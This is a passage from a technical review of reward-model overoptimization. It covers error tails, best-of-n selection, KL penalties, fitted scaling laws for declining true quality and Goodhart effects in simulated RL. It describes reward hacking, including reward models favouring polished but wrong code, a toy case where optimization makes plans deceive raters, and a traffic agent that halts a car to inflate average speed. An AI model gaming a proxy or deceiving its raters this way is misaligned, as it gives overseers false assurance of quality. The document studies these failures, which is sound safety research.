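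Majka and El-Mhamdi also work out a case that they classify as heavy-tailed. The goal is exponential with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. Given V, the probability of an error above x is

exp(−V·[(x/η)^(b−1) − 1]) for x ≥ η,

where η is the smallest possible error and b now stands for the shape of the tail. With b = 2, for example, the average error is 2η for a plan of quality 1 and 11η for a plan of quality 0.1. Raters overrate every plan, and the bad ones most of all. As the threshold rises, expected quality falls to its minimum, roughly as (η/t)^(b−1).

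Larger b means a thinner tail, so here a thinner tail makes quality fall faster, whereas under independence thinner tails are always safer in the limit. When the tail is thin, a very large error is an even stronger sign of low quality, because only plans with V close to 0 can produce one. With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, expected quality is about 0.1 for b = 2 and about 0.001 for b = 4.

Whether the error is heavy-tailed also depends on how one measures it. Over all plans, the error follows a power law. But at any fixed level of quality above 0, its tail is exponential if b is 2 and thinner if b is larger. The heavy tail comes from mixing light-tailed errors of very different sizes. Someone who measured the error separately among good, average and bad plans could find light tails in each group, even though selecting for the highest ratings would drive quality to its minimum.

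### Where could the dependence come from?

The error in these examples is random, but a wrong assumption can produce the same pattern without any randomness. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content over 100 rounds to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy is the user's estimated satisfaction, calculated as if tastes drift slowly when they actually drift quickly. The researchers drew 100,000 values of a parameter that controls how fast the algorithm changes its recommendations.

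The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across these values. The best available setting had a true value of 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986. The mistaken assumption matters little for some settings and a great deal for others, and optimization selected a setting where it matters a great deal. The authors present this as suggestive rather than as strong evidence about real systems. The errors also appeared to be heavy-tailed, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of dependence.

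Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw true quality decline in their experiments with reward models because the errors depended on true quality. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, and independent, light-tailed errors should have prevented the decline. They suggest that outputs with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. A reward model whose errors were independent of human preferences might avoid the problem, though they don't know how to build one.

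They add that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones do not. The earlier example of careless raters suggests another explanation that requires neither heavy tails nor dependence. But independent errors of that kind could explain only a decline from a peak, not a fall below the base model's level.

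## Do the errors of real reward models have light tails?

The claim that open reward models appear light-tailed comes largely from tests that Kwa and colleagues ran in 2024 on two models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model from the Pythia family and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. The researchers had both models score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts that the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat generated, each from five random opening tokens.

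### Reading a tail from a sample

A probability plot shows the sorted scores against the values a reference distribution would produce at the same ranks. If the distribution fits, the points form a straight line. With an exponential reference, the points curve upward at the right-hand end if the scores are heavy-tailed, and downward if their tails are thinner than exponential.

The Hill estimator measures how quickly a power-law tail falls. Sort the scores from the highest down, U₁ ≥ U₂ ≥ …, and compare the top k with the next one:

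H = (1/k)·Σ log(Uᵢ/Uₖ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to k.

If P(U > u) falls like u⁻ᵃ, H is close to 1/a for every k that stays within the tail. For the t⁻³ tail from the earlier examples, H is about 1/3. If the tail is light, H keeps shrinking as k gets smaller, so a plot of H against k never levels off.

The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on Llama's texts did too, apart from some skew towards low scores. The Hill plot for those texts did not level off, and the exponential plot bent downwards.

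Starling's scores on random tokens gave a mixed result. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and an outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate settled near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated over the rest. A stable 0.20 would mean a power law with an exponent of 5, but Kwa and colleagues judged the plot consistent with a light tail. They gave more weight to the result on Llama's texts, because a chat model is a more reasonable base model than random tokens.

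Values near 0.20 are weak evidence of heavy tails, because light-tailed distributions can produce similar values. In 30,000 draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, H averages about 0.18 for the top 300 values and 0.13 for the top 30. The estimate also depends on where the scores' zero point is. Adding 5 to every value would cut 0.18 to about 0.10, and a reward model's zero point is usually arbitrary because people only judge which of two answers is better.

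Standard distributions with different tails can also fit the same scores. Yano and colleagues fitted several to the scores of correct answers to math problems. For one reward model, a skewed normal distribution, which has light tails, passed a test of fit in 74% of cases, while a skewed t-distribution, which has heavy tails, passed in 81%. Most of the data in such a test come from the middle of the distribution, where the two can look almost identical.

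### Searching for extreme scores

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a program that repeatedly altered a 133-token sequence to raise its Starling score. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence scored about 2.24, while texts generated by Llama averaged about −0.33. The probability of Llama generating that sequence is roughly 1 in 10⁵⁸².

Suppose a model behaved like Llama 99% of the time and produced this sequence the other 1%. Its KL divergence from Llama would be

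0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its average score would rise by 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026. (The paper's printed calculation has two sign slips, but these are the results it reports.) Conditioning could use the same 13.35 nats to keep only the top 1 in 630,000 texts, which would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations if scores were normal. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the sequence would have had to score more than 1,335 points above average to be worth producing. It scored 2.6 above.

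So this search found nothing like the policies in Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues, which get a very high expected score with almost no divergence. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

Zhang and colleagues measured the tail in their own search for overrated token sequences, using a different reward model. They estimated E[e^(tU)], which grows faster with t when high scores are more common. Under a KL penalty, it grew faster than it would for a standard normal distribution. But the average of e^(tU) over any finite sample is finite, so this comparison can show that a tail is heavier than normal but not that it is heavy in the strict sense. The scores also came from a model being optimized, whereas the theorems about KL penalties concern the tail under the base model.

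### The proxy's tail and the error's tail

All these tests measure the tail of the proxy, U. Kwa and colleagues call a light-tailed U a strong indication that the error is light-tailed too, and regard exceptions as unusual. Because X = U − V, an error above 2x requires either a score above x or a quality below −x:

P(X > 2x) ≤ P(U > x) + P(V < −x).

Light-tailed scores therefore guarantee light-tailed overestimates only if terrible outcomes are rare enough as well. A plan with a rating of 8 and a true quality of −1,000,000 has an error of just over a million, but its rating looks ordinary. Such losses may be too rare to matter for conversational answers, but among plans that people will carry out, a few could be enormously worse than the rest, and the distribution of ratings would not show this.

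When answers are either right or wrong, V is 0 or 1, so error and score differ by at most one point and their tails have the same shape. But the result of best-of-n depends on whether the answers in the tail are right or wrong, which can't be determined from the tail's shape alone.

Yano and colleagues come closer to answering that, because they measured the scores of correct and wrong answers separately. The scores of wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of 18 combinations of a reward model and a set of mathematics answers. In 12 of those 16, however, their upper tail was shorter than their lower tail, so much of the extra spread may not harm best-of-n.

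Rescaling the scores also changes the tail shape. Raising them to a high power, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes a light tail heavy, and taking logarithms can do the reverse. If P(U > u) falls like u⁻³, for example, the logarithm of U has an exponential tail. But taking logarithms preserves the ranking, so it won't repair best-of-n if heavy-tailed error had spoiled it. This is consistent with the favourable theorems for light tails, which require the error to be independent of the goal. An error that was independent on the original scale generally isn't on the new one.

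The scale does matter for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the data used to train reward models barely determine it for the highest scores. In the usual method, a gap of d points between two answers means that people prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). That probability is 99.995% for a gap of 10 points and 99.9999998% for a gap of 20. No realistic number of human comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two, so the spacing of extreme scores depends mostly on how the model extrapolates.

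Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) nevertheless based a selection method, *Best-of-Tails*, on the shape of the score distribution. As Gui and colleagues describe it, the method uses a Hill estimate on normalized scores to choose between trusting high scores and treating them with caution. Yano and colleagues object that best-of-n can keep improving under heavy-tailed scores if right answers have the heavier tail. The method does have the advantage of not needing labels that show which answers are right, since developers often have none.

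### Checking whether the top-scoring answers are right

With labels, one can check directly whether quality falls among the highest-scoring outputs. Gui and colleagues rank the answers to each problem by score and let Q(u) be the average quality at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

They credit this approach to Khalaf and colleagues (2025), whose *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also proposes using labelled validation data to tune the strength of selection. The weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the top ranks as n grows. With n = 64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1%.

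Gui and colleagues proved that the best-of-n curve can't change direction more times than Q does. If Q rises throughout, extra samples never lower average quality. If Q has a single peak, average quality under best-of-n has at most one peak. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect Q, because Q uses only their ranks.

In their simulated pools, a more accurate proxy delayed and reduced the decline in the goal but did not remove it. With t-distributed error (2.5 degrees of freedom) and a goal with standard deviation 1, the best n was 12 when the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.5. Increasing the correlation to 0.95 raised the best n to 32 and cut the loss between the best n and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30.

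In a test on real answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 school-level word problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored each answer with and without the question, which made 16 combinations of task, model and format. None of the eight combinations that included the question had a statistically supported decline by n = 256.

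The one clear failure came from Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500, when it was given only the answers. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The top 1% of answers by score were right 3.1 points less often than average. When the model was also given the question, the top 1% were right 5.4 points more often than average.

The missing question alone doesn't explain this failure. When the researchers kept the normal chat format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, the top 1% were again better than average, by 4.9 points, with no supported decline. Even attaching each answer to the wrong question didn't produce one. In the format that failed, the answer replaced the user's message, which the researchers consider an important possible cause. Developers would normally show a reward model the question, so the failure is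 better evidence about unfamiliar inputs than about ordinary use.

### Failures in programming tasks

Gui and colleagues then used PPE, a public dataset for testing reward models. It contains 32 answers to each prompt from four language models released in 2024, on mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. They tested thirteen reward models on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 model-task pairs, the four top-scoring answers out of 32 were right at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in MBPP+, the programming task.

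| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top eighth compared with average, in points | Best n | Accuracy lost between best n and n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 0.387 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.452 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 0.477 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.464 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.514 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus 7B | 0.537 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |

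Starling 7B-alpha has the worst result in the third column, though its scores on Llama's texts had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 points less often than choosing at random. The two tests used very different texts, so the results don't conflict. But anyone who took the earlier measurement to mean that best-of-n was safe with Starling would have been badly wrong about these programs.

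Four of the six models have a rank accuracy below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. They rank programs badly in general, not just in the tail, and a standard accuracy test would have revealed this. Eurus comes closest to the dangerous pattern, in which selection helps at first and then does harm, but its accuracy peaked as early as n = 2.

Gui and colleagues also tested whether the check could guide a developer. They used half of the prompts to decide whether to limit n and where to set the limit, measured the effect on the other half, and then repeated this with the halves swapped. The limit brought a statistically supported gain in nine of the 130 tests, and eight of those nine were in programming.

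They compared three warning signs by the chance that each ranks a case where the limit helped above one where it didn't. The quality of the top answers reached 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972, a difference well within the uncertainty. The spread of scores in the upper tail, which needs no labels, reached only 0.355, with a 95% interval (0.133 to 0.589) that includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. With only nine successes, these figures are imprecise, but they don't support predicting harm from the scores alone.

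The highest-scoring wrong programs tended to be polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid code, define the requested function and include a description of it, but less likely to contain examples or tests. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that large errors occur when an output has features that a reward model favours but that don't make the output correct.

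The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. The top eighth by Eurus's scores were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models in the table also had positive results for some program-writing models and negative results for others. A developer who replaces the base model would therefore have to repeat the check, even with the same reward model and tasks.

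### What a finite sample can miss

Suppose one output in 10,000 is bad and bad outputs always get the highest score. Best-of-n then selects a bad output whenever the n samples contain at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

| Number of samples, n | Chance of selecting a bad output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

A developer who tried best-of-100 on 20 prompts would have an 82% chance of seeing no failures. Reinforcement learning could optimize further than best-of-n at any practical n. A model that produced nothing but these bad outputs would have a KL divergence from the base model of log 10,000, only about 9.2 nats.

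Tail measurements might not reveal this defect even if the sample contained it. A sample of 16,000 outputs would include at least one bad output about 80% of the time, but that output might score only slightly higher than the best good one. The score distribution would then look as light-tailed as before. Average measures would hardly change either, because the defect affects one output in 10,000. To find the defect, someone would have to judge whether the top-scoring outputs were good.

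The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B shows how a limited number of samples can hide a real decline. Gui and colleagues found that its accuracy on MATH-500 was highest at n = 256, the largest value they could test. Yano and colleagues tested it on a broader set of problems, with 10,000 answers per problem from other language models. Average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192, where it reached 37.5%.

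That average combined problems where more samples helped with problems where they eventually hurt. On the second group, accuracy rose from 25.2% at n = 32 to 26.1% at n = 512, then fell to 17.9% at n = 8,192. The researchers chose this group because best-of-n had backfired on it, so the fall is expected. But a test that stopped at 256 samples would have ended while accuracy was still rising.

Gui and colleagues proved that this limitation applies to every finite test. For any best-of-n curve measured up to some n, even one that rises steadily, another reward model could have almost the same curve over that range and still lose all the benefit of selection at larger n. Only an assumption about the untested part of the tail can rule this out.

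A test can still put an upper bound on how common a failure is. If N random outputs contain no failures, then with 95% confidence, failures make up less than about 3/N of the base model's outputs. For 16,000 outputs, the bound is about 1 in 5,300, and at that rate best-of-5,300 could still select a bad output 63% of the time. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take about three million outputs with no failures. If bad outputs always score highest, people need to inspect only the few at the top, but the developer still has to generate and score all three million, and repeat this whenever the base model changes.

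## How does true quality change as a reward model is optimized harder?

To measure how quality changes under optimization, researchers have to judge many outputs at each strength of optimization, which is expensive if people do the judging. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model instead of people.

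### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality V. This gold reward model came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, scaled so that the base model's answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

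The gold score follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many questions. On a single question, it changes erratically as best-of-n samples more answers. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

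The riddle also illustrates a weakness of the design, because the gold model scored the pothole above the usual answer, a sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any difference between the gold labels and what people want. They also warn that different reward models may make similar mistakes, in which case a proxy would agree with a gold model more than with people.

### Two curves that rise and fall

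Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The average gold score followed

V = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

V = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are positive numbers that the researchers fitted to the data. They differ between the two methods and between proxies.

The square root is a natural scale because, if quality were normally distributed and the proxy perfect, the best achievable quality would rise linearly with d. In both formulas, the β term bends the line downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute this bend mostly to extremal failure, in which the proxy scores outputs unlike those it was trained on. They attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy's own score to regressional failure.

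Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse, extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

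The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the curve's height is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The whole gain is lost when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β·exp(α/β − 1). It falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β). This distance is e times the distance at the peak, and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

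If r is the distance divided by the distance at which the gold score peaks, then the gold score as a fraction of its peak value is r(2 − r) for best-of-n and r(1 − log r) for reinforcement learning. Neither formula depends on α or β, so every fitted curve for a given method has the same shape.

| Distance, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: gain as a share of the peak | Reinforcement learning: gain as a share of the peak |
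|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −195% | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | −800% | −155% |

For best-of-n, true quality declines very slowly as n increases past its best value. If quality peaks at n = 32, the formula predicts that the whole gain is lost at about 60,000 samples. If it peaks at n = 1,000, that happens at about 50 billion. A developer who used two or three times the best n would barely notice the drop.

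However, neither curve has a lower bound. Gao and colleagues write that the β term results in "an unbounded loss of utility" in the limit, so even a gradual decline can lead to an arbitrarily large loss if the formulas still hold under that much optimization.

Losses in true quality probably don't grow without limit. Best-of-n selects one of n drafts, so its average quality can't be below that of the worst draft. If gold scores are normally distributed, the worst of n drafts is about √(2 log n) standard deviations below average, a gap that grows roughly in proportion to d. The predicted loss grows with d², so it eventually exceeds this limit. The formula for reinforcement learning also exceeds it, though usually at a much larger d. A good fit in the tested range therefore doesn't prove that losses are unlimited, and it gives no reason to expect them to stop at any particular level.

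### What moves the peak

Larger reward models performed better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. The location of the peak depends exponentially on 1/β, so a small reduction in β can move it a long way. With α = 1, for example, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 55 nats and raises its height from 1.4 to 2.5.

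More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same data again didn't help much. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average log loss on test pairs was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655.

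Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also similar. They had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. The result is reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

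Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given divergence but did not change the gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a lower divergence, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Stopping early can still prevent a large drop in true quality, as it may have done in the language-model test in *Correlated Proxies*. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

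Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to reduce it, so a safe divergence for one method can't be used to judge what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold scores against proxy scores. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

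Developers can also collect fresh judgements during training and retrain the proxy. Suppose that they do this k times, that each round covers a distance of d/k, and that α and β stay the same. The total gain is then

k·(d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

By this formula, the peak is k times as high as with a single proxy and occurs at k times the distance. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once k is too large, because the rounds become too short for the fitted curve to apply, but they didn't test this.

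### Methods without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. They rely on the exponential tilt that a KL penalty produces. If a model is optimal for some reward under this penalty, we can calculate that reward from how much more likely the model makes each answer than the base model does. These methods therefore adjust the language model until this implicit reward is higher for the answers people preferred than for the ones they rejected.

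The decline also occurred without a separate proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three direct methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven penalty strengths. Their gold score was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset.

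For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Under weak penalties, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's was less prone to decline, especially with IPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives one reason why DPO overfits more easily than reinforcement learning: its KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training.

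Summary length was part of the problem, since smaller models relied more on length as a sign of quality. But correcting for length didn't stop the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences also had little or no correlation with the quality of the model's summaries.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The two curves are similar near the peak but diverge beyond it. At four times the peak's value of d, Gao's formula gives a loss of about 1.5 times the peak gain, while the quadratic in d gives a loss of 8 times. The data can't distinguish between the two, so they can't support a forecast that far out. Both formulas must also eventually fail for win rates, which can't fall below 0%.

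### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the highest achievable gain grows like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. The gain over the base model is then at most

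σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL part is the same limit that applied to KL penalties when quality is normally distributed. The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. So even a developer who uses the comparisons perfectly can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM answers. Once the divergence exceeds log(1 + 2pM), allowing more divergence can't raise the limit.

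To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the peak gold score under best-of-n for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The trend held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, but √(log M) then explained less of the variation, roughly 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies.

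For the smallest proxy, the data don't distinguish √(log M) from log M, which explained 99.0% of the variation without noise and slightly more than √(log M) with noise. Under either law, the benefit of extra data diminishes quickly. If √(log M) is right, repeating the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require increasing the total to about 1.2 billion.

The theory explains why gains run out, but not why quality falls. Aouad and colleagues prove that the limit is achievable up to a constant factor by using an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected quality given all the comparisons. This proxy's expected score equals the expected gold score for every policy, so optimizing it harder can never lower the expected gold score. A decline requires a proxy that misestimates expected quality from the comparisons, as a trained neural network can.

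Other recent measurements don't fit a single curve. In the tests by Gui and colleagues and by Yano and colleagues, quality fell early in some cases, late in others, and often not at all within the tested range. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against recorded KL values and calls the result "not a fitted KL scaling law". Some of the recorded values are negative, which a true KL divergence can't be.

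### A decline without noise or large errors

True quality can also rise and then fall in very simple settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. As in the picture used by Skalse and colleagues, the proxy and the goal each have a direction of steepest increase in the space of action frequencies. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces in this space. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first also raises the goal. Eventually, the policy reaches a face and has to slide along it, and this new direction can lower the goal.

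Suppose a system chooses between task A, task B and doing nothing. The proxy gives 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for nothing, while the true values are 1, 3 and 0. The angle between proxy and goal is exactly 60 degrees. The system starts by choosing at random and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | Share of A | Share of B | Share of nothing | Proxy | Goal |
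|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| The system stops doing nothing | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the system replaces idleness with work, which raises both the proxy and the goal. Once it never idles, it can raise the proxy only by giving up B for A, and the goal falls below its starting value. The error is never larger than 2 and involves no randomness, so neither heavy tails nor noise causes the decline. Unlike the decline in Gao's fitted curves, this one ends, because the system eventually reaches the policy that is best for the proxy.

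To see how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They drew two random reward functions, used one as the goal, and made ten proxies by mixing in growing amounts of the other. Reward under the goal function rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage is of experiments, not environments, and includes drops of any size. It also depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail.

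The same geometry gives a stopping rule. Suppose the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, some possible goal lies at an angle of φ + θ to the movement, and that goal falls if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. To ensure that no possible goal falls, developers should stop once the proxy rises at less than sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example, the rate falls to 33% of the steepest once the system stops idling. With θ = 60 degrees, the rule requires at least 87%, so training stops at the best point it reaches, where the goal is 1.80.

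In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline. But it stops training as soon as continuing would reduce reward under at least one possible goal, even if it would still increase reward under the real one. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the developers in the example had believed that θ was at most 15 degrees, the rule would have required only 26% of the steepest rate, and training would have continued to the worst point in the table.

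### Why does quality fall if the tails are light?

The decline in Gao's experiments puzzled Kwa and colleagues because the open reward models they had tested looked light-tailed. They suspect that the errors depended on quality, but they didn't test this. They also mention that the open models may have heavy tails that their tests missed, or that only OpenAI's models may have had heavy tails.

Gao's results are evidence against heavy tails in OpenAI's models, at least within the range of best-of-n. The proxy scores eventually rose roughly in proportion to √KL, and slightly more slowly for best-of-n, as normally distributed scores would. Going from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 raises the expected highest score by about a third if scores are normal, but almost fourfold if their tail falls like t⁻³. Scores also grew roughly in proportion to √KL under reinforcement learning, so training didn't find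 the rare, enormous scores that make a KL penalty fail, though they could still exist where neither method reached.

If the scores were exactly normal, dependence between quality and error would be the only explanation left. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, both variables are normal. So if the error were independent of quality, both would be normal, and expected quality would rise linearly with the score. Real scores are only approximately normal, so they could still include a small, unusual component, such as ratings from careless raters.

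In at least one case, the error is clearly not independent of true quality. Choosing among 32 programs by Starling's scores gave worse results than choosing at random, which independent error can't cause, however heavy or light its tails are. The same reasoning would rule out independence for any of Gao's best-of-n curves that fell clearly below zero.

A simple kind of dependence reproduces the best-of-n formula. Suppose that proxy scores are standard normal under the base model, that quality also has a standard deviation of 1, and that answers with a score of u have an average quality of

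au − b(u² − 1).

For large n, the winner's score is about √2·d, so its expected quality is roughly √2·a·d − 2b·d², which has the form d(α − βd) with α = √2·a and β = 2b. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, average quality is 1.1 at a score of 2, peaks at 1.3 at a score of 3.5, and falls back to 0.1 at a score of 7.

In this model, the correlation between score and quality under the base model is exactly a, whatever the value of b. With a correlation of 0.7, quality could therefore either rise forever or eventually collapse as the proxy is optimized harder. To estimate b, a developer would have to check whether average quality bends downwards among the highest-scoring answers.

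## Does the decline stay gradual as systems become more capable?

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted for average quality bend downwards gradually as a developer optimizes a single system harder. Quality might still drop suddenly from one system to the next as capability rises, or on individual tasks while the average over many tasks falls smoothly.

Even for a single system, the same decline can look gradual or abrupt, depending on the scale. Suppose a base model writes honest plans except once in a million attempts, when it writes one that deceives the raters and gets one extra point. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the deceptive plan by e^(1/β).

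| β | Share of deceptive plans | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Halving β takes this system from almost always honest to almost always deceptive. But the share of deceptive plans grows roughly in proportion to the divergence, so average quality would decline smoothly when plotted against the divergence, or against its square root as in Gao's curves.

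Averages over tasks can hide sudden failures. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and on each one an agent does honest work worth 1 until it is capable enough to find a trick that scores slightly higher on the proxy but is worth 0. If the tricks are spread evenly in difficulty, average quality falls by 0.01 at a time, even though quality on each task drops from 1 to 0 all at once. Someone who relies on one of these tasks can't tell from the average when the agent will start to fail at it.

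### Sharp drops in simulated environments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave early evidence of abrupt decline across systems. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxies and varied capability mainly by scaling the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell sharply at a certain size, and the agents' behaviour changed too.

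| Environment | How the proxy departs from the goal | True reward as networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Sharp fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Sharp fall |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Sharp fall |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No fall |
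| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Sharp fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Fall without a sharp change |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Agents with small networks merge and slow the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stop the car before the merge so the highway traffic never has to slow down. If 20 cars all drive at 20 metres per second, and one stops so that the other 19 can drive at 22, the average speed rises to 20.9 even though the stopped car never arrives.

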